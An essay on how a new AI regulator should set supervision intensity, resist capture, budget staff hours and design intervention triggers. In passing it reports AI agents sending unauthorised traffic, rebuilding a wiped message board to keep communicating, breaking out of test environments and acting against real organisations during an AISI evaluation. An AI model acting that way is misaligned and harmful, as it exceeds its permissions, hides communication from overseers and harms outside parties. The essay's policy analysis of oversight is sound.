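Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of material capture among US bank examiners. That is reassuring but may not apply to AI, where the pay gap between regulators and industry is larger and an official's next employer is likely to be one of a handful of developers.

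The evidence of cultural capture is stronger. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred to banks and were reluctant to disagree with colleagues. One said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. These insiders spoke candidly, but people explaining a disaster may exaggerate how much they were discouraged from speaking up.

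The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman deal as "legal but shady". The team raised it only mildly with the bank, and afterwards someone worried about putting Goldman on the defensive. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing her performance. A court later threw out her lawsuit. The recordings are good evidence of how deferential the supervisors sounded, but they do not prove that Segarra was right about the policy.

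In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks, including by keeping better records of decisions. This is evidence that safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show that examiners were captured. Better records would help with both kinds of capture, because a manager who softens a finding would have to sign and explain the change.

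Cultural influence in AI may not always favour developers. According to Mint, the UK institute's technical staff came from AI safety organisations and universities as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of the staff want more government intervention. They may be right, but a regulator whose staff all come from the same small community is likely to share that community's blind spots. It should recruit from several developers and from outside the field, keep staff off cases involving a former employer, and require them to sell any shares they own in that employer.

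### What the remedies cost

Wills's longer article on supervising AI developers lists ways to reduce capture. Most of them also make it harder for supervisors to know a company well:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost in knowledge of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating supervisors at least every five years | Breaks up close relationships | Newcomers need months to learn how a developer works |
| Working away from the company's offices | Reduces daily contact with its staff | Fewer informal conversations that might reveal a problem |
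| Cooling-off period of several years before joining a supervised company | Removes the prospect of an immediate job | Puts off recruits with recent experience inside a developer |
| Horizontal reviews | Let supervisors compare one company's excuses with what others manage to do | Less time for problems peculiar to one developer |
| Several overlapping agencies | A company has to win over all of them | Each agency may have only part of the picture |
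| Peer review by another regulator | Outsiders question the team's conclusions | Very little, though the reviewers know the company less well |
| Hiring people with different outlooks | Makes shared assumptions easier to notice | Some recruits start with less technical knowledge |
| A devil's advocate | Someone has to argue against the team's view | Almost none |

If a supervisor needs six months to learn how a developer works and moves on after five years, they spend a tenth of their time learning. At the New York Fed, where team leaders stayed for about 2.3 years on average, that share would be more than a fifth. Rotating one or two people at a time is therefore much better than replacing a whole team, especially since thrifts took on much more risk after most of their supervisors left at once.

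Long cooling-off periods could do the most damage to recruitment. An engineer who could earn £400,000 a year at a developer but accepts £150,000 from the regulator gives up £500,000 over two years. A two-year ban on working for any developer afterwards could cost her up to £800,000 more, so the ban would put her off more than the low salary does. The regulator could pay her usual salary during the ban, which would cost it £300,000. It could also bar her only from the companies she had supervised, although horizontal reviews might bring her into contact with most of them. A paid ban of six months to a year seems a better compromise than one of several years. Britain is already reconsidering its restrictions. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules on jobs that senior officials take after leaving government.

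Appointing a devil's advocate takes few resources but probably does little on its own. Beim's interviews suggest that New York Fed staff already had doubts and kept them to themselves, and colleagues can easily discount an objection from someone whose job is to object. Peer review should work better because the reviewers do not depend on the team's managers for promotion.

### Keeping developers' secrets

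Hackers have good reason to target a supervisor because it may know about dangerous abilities in unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses in developers' safeguards. If it also held copies of model weights, one break-in could expose several companies' work and let the thief run the models without the developers' monitoring. Governments are not especially good at preventing break-ins. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

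The best way for a regulator to protect sensitive information is to hold less of it. Officials can usually test a model on the developer's own systems and take away only the results. This makes it easier for the developer to watch the tests and prepare for them next time, but the EU's power to have logging switched off reduces some of that risk. A regulator can also give each official access only to information about the companies they work on. Horizontal reviews, which compare several companies, need an exception, so a small team with higher security clearance could carry them out.

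An official who moves to a developer might also bring knowledge of a rival's training methods, and this risk is a better argument for a cooling-off period than the fear of lenient supervision. The UK institute binds its staff with strict non-disclosure agreements, and any AI regulator will need something similar. These agreements should still let staff tell a legislative committee in private if their superiors suppress a finding. Otherwise, Congress might never learn what evaluators at the US centre found, since the administration has stopped publication there.

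## How intensive a new AI regulator should be in its first two years

A new AI regulator has to choose a level of supervision before it has much evidence, so it should expect to change that level later. Seven regulators in finance, nuclear power, aviation and AI started at very different levels, and most of them changed course after an accident or under political pressure:

| Regulator | Starting level | What changed it | Direction | Blind spot |
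|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Services Authority | Light for banks it scored as low risk | Failures of Northern Rock and RBS | Tighter | Weak funding and assets that it had not analysed |
| US Federal Reserve | Close for the largest banks after 2008, lighter for SVB | A 2018 law, then new leadership in 2025 | Looser | How fast depositors would leave |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 | Davis-Besse and the 2001 attacks, then a good safety record and political pressure | Tighter, then looser | Faults that nobody had found |
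| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Strict restart reviews, weak inspections | An international review and a new law | Tighter inspections | Data that companies held back |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Most checks delegated to Boeing | Two crashes and a door-plug failure, then better inspection results | Tighter, then looser | Design changes and doubts known inside Boeing |
| EU AI Office | Informal dialogue | New powers and the 2026 breakouts | Tighter | Incidents that developers had missed |
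| New York's DIGIT | Filings only, from January 2027 | Nothing yet | None yet | Unreleased models and full risk assessments |

Most of these blind spots were inside the companies. A regulator that intervenes too often or too rarely can adjust within weeks, but only if it has enough information to notice the mistake. It therefore has two separate choices to make: how much information to collect and how readily to intervene. The main views on where to start differ in how they combine the two.

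### Start light and tighten on evidence

The case for starting with light supervision is that AI changes too fast for lasting requirements, developers know the most about precautions, and the regulator will learn from disclosures when to tighten. Singer and colleagues make a similar case for California's law, but they also want strong verification, so they would probably not accept light supervision for long.

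AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to avoid detailed rules but a weaker reason to avoid close supervision. A bad rule can stay in force for years, while a supervisor can cancel a weekly meeting as soon as it proves useless. Developers may not take precautions that mainly benefit other people, even though they know more about precautions than the regulator does.

It is also doubtful that light supervision would produce the evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the EU, California and New York laws and a proposed federal one, and finds that all of them could leave gaps in oversight of models that developers use only inside the company. Customers and researchers soon discover some of a released model's faults, but nobody outside the company can do this for an internal model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists several groups that can alert the EU's regulators,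 including whistleblowers and companies that build on a model. It still concludes that supervision falls almost entirely on the AI Office and national authorities, partly because so little information is public.

The biggest problem is timing. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?*. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days. If the company's own engineers took two months to recognise the problem, officials reading quarterly summaries would probably have taken longer.

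Some of the evidence is also now available. Singer and colleagues themselves write that risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented. A regulator that promised in 2025 to tighten supervision when it saw real incidents would now have to do so.

### Start close and relax later

Michael Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for what he calls dedicated continuous supervision. Each of the most important developers would have its own team of officials, who would receive information all the time and get to know that particular company. His case rests on several claims about the industry:

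| Claim | How well it holds for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Companies learn to game predictable reports | Probably true, though Bennett is unsure how far it applies to AI |
| Outsiders need a long time to understand such complex companies | True |
| Dangers can develop between scheduled reviews | True, especially when a developer uses a new model for its own research before releasing it |
| Accidents could be costly enough to justify the expense | Likely, but nobody can measure the probability |
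| There are few enough companies to give each a team | True for now, since Bennett counts only three to six at the US frontier |

Bennett does not think the officials need to be based at the company. He also warns that banking and nuclear power may be closely supervised partly for political reasons, so the practice in those industries does not prove that close supervision is worth the money.

These claims support starting with close supervision, but they are little help in deciding how to relax it later. A regulator might never learn that it could safely do less, because catastrophes are too rare for it to tell whether its work was useful. Wills adds that a supervisor's remit tends to expand, which increases the burden on companies and distracts officials from the most serious risks.

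A new regulator may also be unable to use all the access it gets. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that because so few people understand these systems, oversight can turn into formal compliance. Inexperienced officials will tend to ask about things that are easy to check, such as missing documents, and the developer's safety engineers will spend their time answering those questions.

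Testing dangerous abilities is risky. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If even AISI can have such an accident, a new regulator should not do similar tests until it has a secure place to run them.

### Wide access, sparing intervention

Wills would give supervisors wide access to information from the start but hold off on rigid rules. The law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

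Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar position. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers apply the principles while the government urgently builds up its expertise, and specific rules would probably follow over time. They list seven assumptions and accept that a regulator may need more rules from the start if those assumptions are wrong:

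| Assumption | How well it holds in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly | Mostly true, though evidence about cyber risks has improved |
| Many safety practices are new | True |
| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Mostly true, though the UK institute has found weaknesses in their safeguards |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | True |
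| Regulators lack expertise and information | True of the EU and New York offices |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | Uncertain |
| Developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the law requires | True of the largest, less clear for small ones |

The assumption about judging practices matters most, because the approach depends on officials recognising a bad safety plan when they read one. FAA staff missed the danger in Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. But they would probably have found it even harder to write a detailed rule for software that did not yet exist, so judging safety plans may still be easier than writing detailed rules.

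Access to information is useful only if the regulator acts on it, and a regulator that intends to intervene sparingly can easily get into the habit of never intervening. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI researchers have worked much more on discovering risks than on making sure someone responds. Switzerland's bank regulator, FINMA, had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but *Who Can Say No?* notes that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

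Some access may come without a law. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. *Who Can Say No?* points out that these evaluators would still lack what makes bank supervisors effective: pay that does not depend on the company, a known series of increasingly strong measures they can take, and the power to stop something.

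Wide access is still the best of these starting points, because it lets a regulator correct its other mistakes. At the few leading developers, the regulator should combine it with Bennett's dedicated teams, since access to thousands of documents achieves little if nobody has time to read them. The regulator should also commit in writing to intervene in certain circumstances, so that a policy of intervening sparingly does not become an excuse for inaction.

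### How many hours are worth paying for

A simple model shows why experts can agree about the danger and still disagree about how much supervision to buy. Suppose a developer has a yearly probability *p* of causing an accident that costs *L*. If officials supervise it for *h* hours a year, the probability falls to p·e^(−kh), where *k* measures how effective each hour is. Each hour costs *c* to the regulator and the company together. The total expected cost for the year is:

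p·e^(−kh)·L + c·h

The regulator should keep adding hours until the next one saves no more than it costs. This happens when kpL·e^(−kh) = c, so the best number of hours is:

h = ln(kpL/c) / k

The formula applies if kpL is greater than c. Otherwise even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the best number is zero. Suppose that *p* is 1%, *L* is $10 billion and *c* is $500:

| Effectiveness (*k*) | Effect of the first 1,000 hours | Best number of hours | Remaining yearly risk |
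|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Cuts the risk by about 10% | About 30,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.00001 | Cuts the risk by about 1% | About 69,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.000001 | Cuts the risk by about 0.1% | 0 | 1% |

In the middle row, less effective supervision calls for more hours. Each hour reduces the risk by less, so the regulator needs more of them, and a $10 billion accident is expensive enough to justify paying for them. Once *k* falls below 0.000005, no hours are worth paying for.

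The answer therefore depends heavily on *k*, which a new regulator knows least about. The measured effects of inspecting factories and banks cannot supply it, because those studies counted common harms. The regulator can still ask how much it would lose by guessing wrong. These are the total expected costs per developer, in millions of dollars a year:

| Hours chosen | If *k* is 0.0001 | If *k* is 0.00001 | If *k* is 0.000001 |
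|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 20 | 89 | 112 |
| 69,000 | 35 | 85 | 128 |

If supervision turns out to be very effective, choosing none costs $80 million a year more than the best choice in the table. With 30,000 hours, the excess is never more than $12 million, however effective supervision is. A regulator that has no idea how effective supervision will be should therefore prefer a substantial amount to either extreme.

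The size of the accident matters too. If *L* were $1 trillion, even the least effective supervision in the table would justify about 3 million hours a year, or some 2,000 full-time staff. Evidence that inspection is inefficient will not persuade people who expect AI accidents that large to support less of it.

*k* is fixed in the model, but a regulator can raise it by using its hours better. Mehta proposes weighting testers' hours by how much access they have. An hour with full access to an AI model's internal workings would count as 1, and an hour with only the ordinary public connection as 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but the difference could easily be that large. If better access raised *k* from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the best number of hours would fall from 69,000 to about 46,000, the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the total cost from $85 million to $33 million. Legislators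 who want to limit the burden on developers should therefore favor giving the regulator more access over giving it more staff.

The model also leaves out the benefits people lose when a regulator delays a useful AI system. That loss depends much more on how often the regulator intervenes than on how many hours it spends monitoring, which is another reason to treat intervention and monitoring separately.

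### A budget for 40 people

Suppose a regulator has 40 staff, about as many as the EU AI Office's safety unit, and each works 1,500 hours a year after holidays and sick leave. It supervises four leading developers and eight smaller ones:

| Use | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Other work, such as legal advice, training and building tests (30%) | 18,000 | 12 |
| Four leading developers, at 9,000 hours each | 36,000 | 24 |
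| Eight other developers, at 500 hours each | 4,000 | 2.7 |
| Reserve for incidents | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Total | 60,000 | 40 |

Each leading developer gets the equivalent of six people, compared with an average of 21 supervisors and specialists at each of the largest firms the New York Fed supervises. Their 9,000 hours are well below the 30,000 in the model, but the first hours reduce risk the most. If *k* is 0.0001, 9,000 hours would cut a developer's yearly risk by about 59%, at a cost of $4.5 million. If *k* is 0.000001, the regulator and the developer would together waste less than $4 million.

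The reserve is the weak point. If one incident needs 5,000 hours, the regulator is 3,000 hours short. It could take those hours from the eight smaller developers, but that would leave each with 125 hours a year, or less than two and a half a week. Taking them all from the developer that had the incident would cut the rest of that developer's supervision by a third, just when the regulator had reason to worry about it.

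It would be better to divide each leading developer's 9,000 hours in advance into a baseline of 6,000 and 3,000 that managers can move to other developers. One incident would take 750 movable hours from each of the other four developers, and two would take 2,000 from each of the other three. A third would use up the movable hours and cut into the baseline. Two serious incidents in a year are quite plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed breakouts in July 2026. The regulator should therefore arrange in advance to borrow experts from other agencies.

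If the 40 people join at a steady rate over the first year, the regulator will have about half the supervision hours of a fully staffed year, or 21,000. After it sets aside the reserve and spends 250 hours on each smaller developer, 4,250 hours will remain for each leading developer, which is less than the baseline. It should spend most of these learning how each company tests, secures and monitors its models, and leave detailed reviews of lesser risks until the second year.

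Some of the smaller developers may soon leave that group. In 2026 AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The regulator would need about eight more staff, allowing for their other work, to move one developer from 500 hours to 9,000, so it needs to start hiring before the developer reaches the frontier.

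### Why a yearly cycle may be too slow

Banks and nuclear plants usually change slowly enough for a thorough review every year or two to be useful, but AI models may change too quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

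AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two models had done so:

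| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If an official had assessed OpenAI's cyber risks in July based on Sol, the assessment would have been badly out of date by mid-November, eight months before the next yearly review.

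The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections was disabled. A network setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These are good reasons not to infer too much about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for the comparison between models, because the older one failed even on this easier version.

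AISI's longer-term measurements also show rapid progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of almost six in a year but only about 1.6 in a quarter.

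A regulator should therefore test the most dangerous abilities of every major new model, and update its view of each leading developer at least once a quarter. It can review slower-moving matters, such as how a developer's board handles risk, once a year. The right interval may also differ between risks, because progress on cyber tasks doesn't show that models are improving as fast at biology or at deceiving their testers.

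Frequent testing will be expensive. AISI needed five months to build a test that models beat the first time AISI used it, so a regulator must always be preparing a harder one. Some checks will need to run automatically between reviews. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that officials can observe autonomous systems in operation only if they automate much of the work, and reports that a UK review has recommended AI-based supervision to the Financial Conduct Authority.

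The regulator should also track whether it is falling behind. *Who Can Say No?* proposes publishing how long a developer took to build each model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If a developer finishes a major model every three months and each review takes four months, the reviewers will check only three of the four models it builds in a year. The paper rightly says that neither number measures safety, since a quick review can be better than a slow one. A more useful warning sign is "review debt", the paper's term for important questions about one model that are still open when the developer trains or releases the next.

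### Triggers, deadlines and expiry dates

The first safeguard against drift is a baseline of supervision that no company can reduce by cooperating. The FSA's regulatory dividend rewarded RBS's cooperation with less scrutiny. An AI regulator should reward cooperation in other ways, such as giving informal advice before it issues a formal order. In the 40-person budget, each leading developer would receive its 6,000 hours of baseline supervision however helpful it was.

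The regulator should also write down in advance what would make it supervise a developer more or less closely. It can describe these events in words, as developers already do, though it cannot copy the nuclear regulator's Action Matrix. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. When Astra's early results were too strong to rule out this level, OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out is a much better standard than the Federal Reserve's, which requires a significant probability of significant harm. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that the company both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

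A regulator's own list might include triggers like these:

| Event | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new model succeeds at a dangerous task that earlier models failed | Officials retest the safeguards against that danger | Start within 14 days |
| A model gains unauthorised access to an outside system | An incident team goes to the developer, and the other leading developers answer the same questions | 72 hours |
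| A serious problem remains after the date set for fixing it | The head of the agency orders a remedy or publishes the reasons for waiting | 10 working days |
| Official tests find no serious defects for four quarters, and the developer has fixed earlier problems on time | Managers move a third of the developer's extra hours elsewhere | Next quarterly review |

Mehta recommends a similar mixture. The regulator would set the normal level of precautions based on past results and tighten them as soon as a new danger sign appeared. It would look back over weeks to a few quarters, a much shorter period than in banking. Mehta would also let officials depart from the indicators if they publicly explain why. This is sensible, because no list of indicators can cover every danger, and developers will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold.

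Whether the regulator relaxes supervision should depend on tests that its officials run themselves. A developer's cooperation is weak evidence of safety, and a year without reported incidents could mean only that nobody noticed them. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins, and later a fourth.

Triggers that tighten supervision within days but take a year to relax it will tend to push the level up. Suppose each of four leading developers has an even chance of setting off a trigger in any year. The chance that none does is only 1 in 16, so the regulator should expect to use many of its extra hours nearly all the time. If all four developers stay at the higher level for two years, the regulator should ask whether the triggers are too sensitive or the baseline is too low.

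Deadlines guard against the opposite danger, delay. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that a concern should go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If each stage had ten days, the independent body would have to decide within a month. A similar limit might have made Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors finish their memorandum. A deadline will sometimes force officials to decide before they are sure, but a mistaken request for more tests does little harm. Officials should have longer to consider taking a popular model off the market, and could restrict its riskiest uses in the meantime.

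Emergency measures should also expire, on terms that depend on why the regulator imposed them. When a regulator restricts every developer because of an accident at one of them, the restriction should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the regulator publishes new reasons to renew it. Regular renewals might have led Japanese officials to judge reactors separately after Fukushima. If the regulator has found a specific defect at one developer, the restriction should last until officials confirm the repair, because the developer could otherwise wait for it to expire. Time that a developer spends withholding information should not count towards any time limit.

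Finally, the regulator should review both kinds of error at the end of each year. To look for excessive intervention, it can record how long each measure delayed a model, how much of the developer's staff time it took, and whether the suspected problem was real. Officials should write down their estimates before they act. Suppose a month's delay would cost people $200 million in lost benefits and would halve the chance of a $10 billion accident. The delay is worthwhile only if that chance was above 4% to begin with. These estimates may all be wrong, but reviewers will be able to see what officials believed and whether they were consistently too pessimistic.

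Insufficient intervention is harder to detect. Reviewers can fully investigate a random sample of the concerns that officials decided not to pursue. After any incident, they can also check what the regulator already knew and for how long. The reviewers should come from outside the supervision teams, which, like rotating staff, helps limit capture. Otherwise a regulator with only 40 people could easily end up reviewing its own work, as the Federal Reserve Board did with its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.
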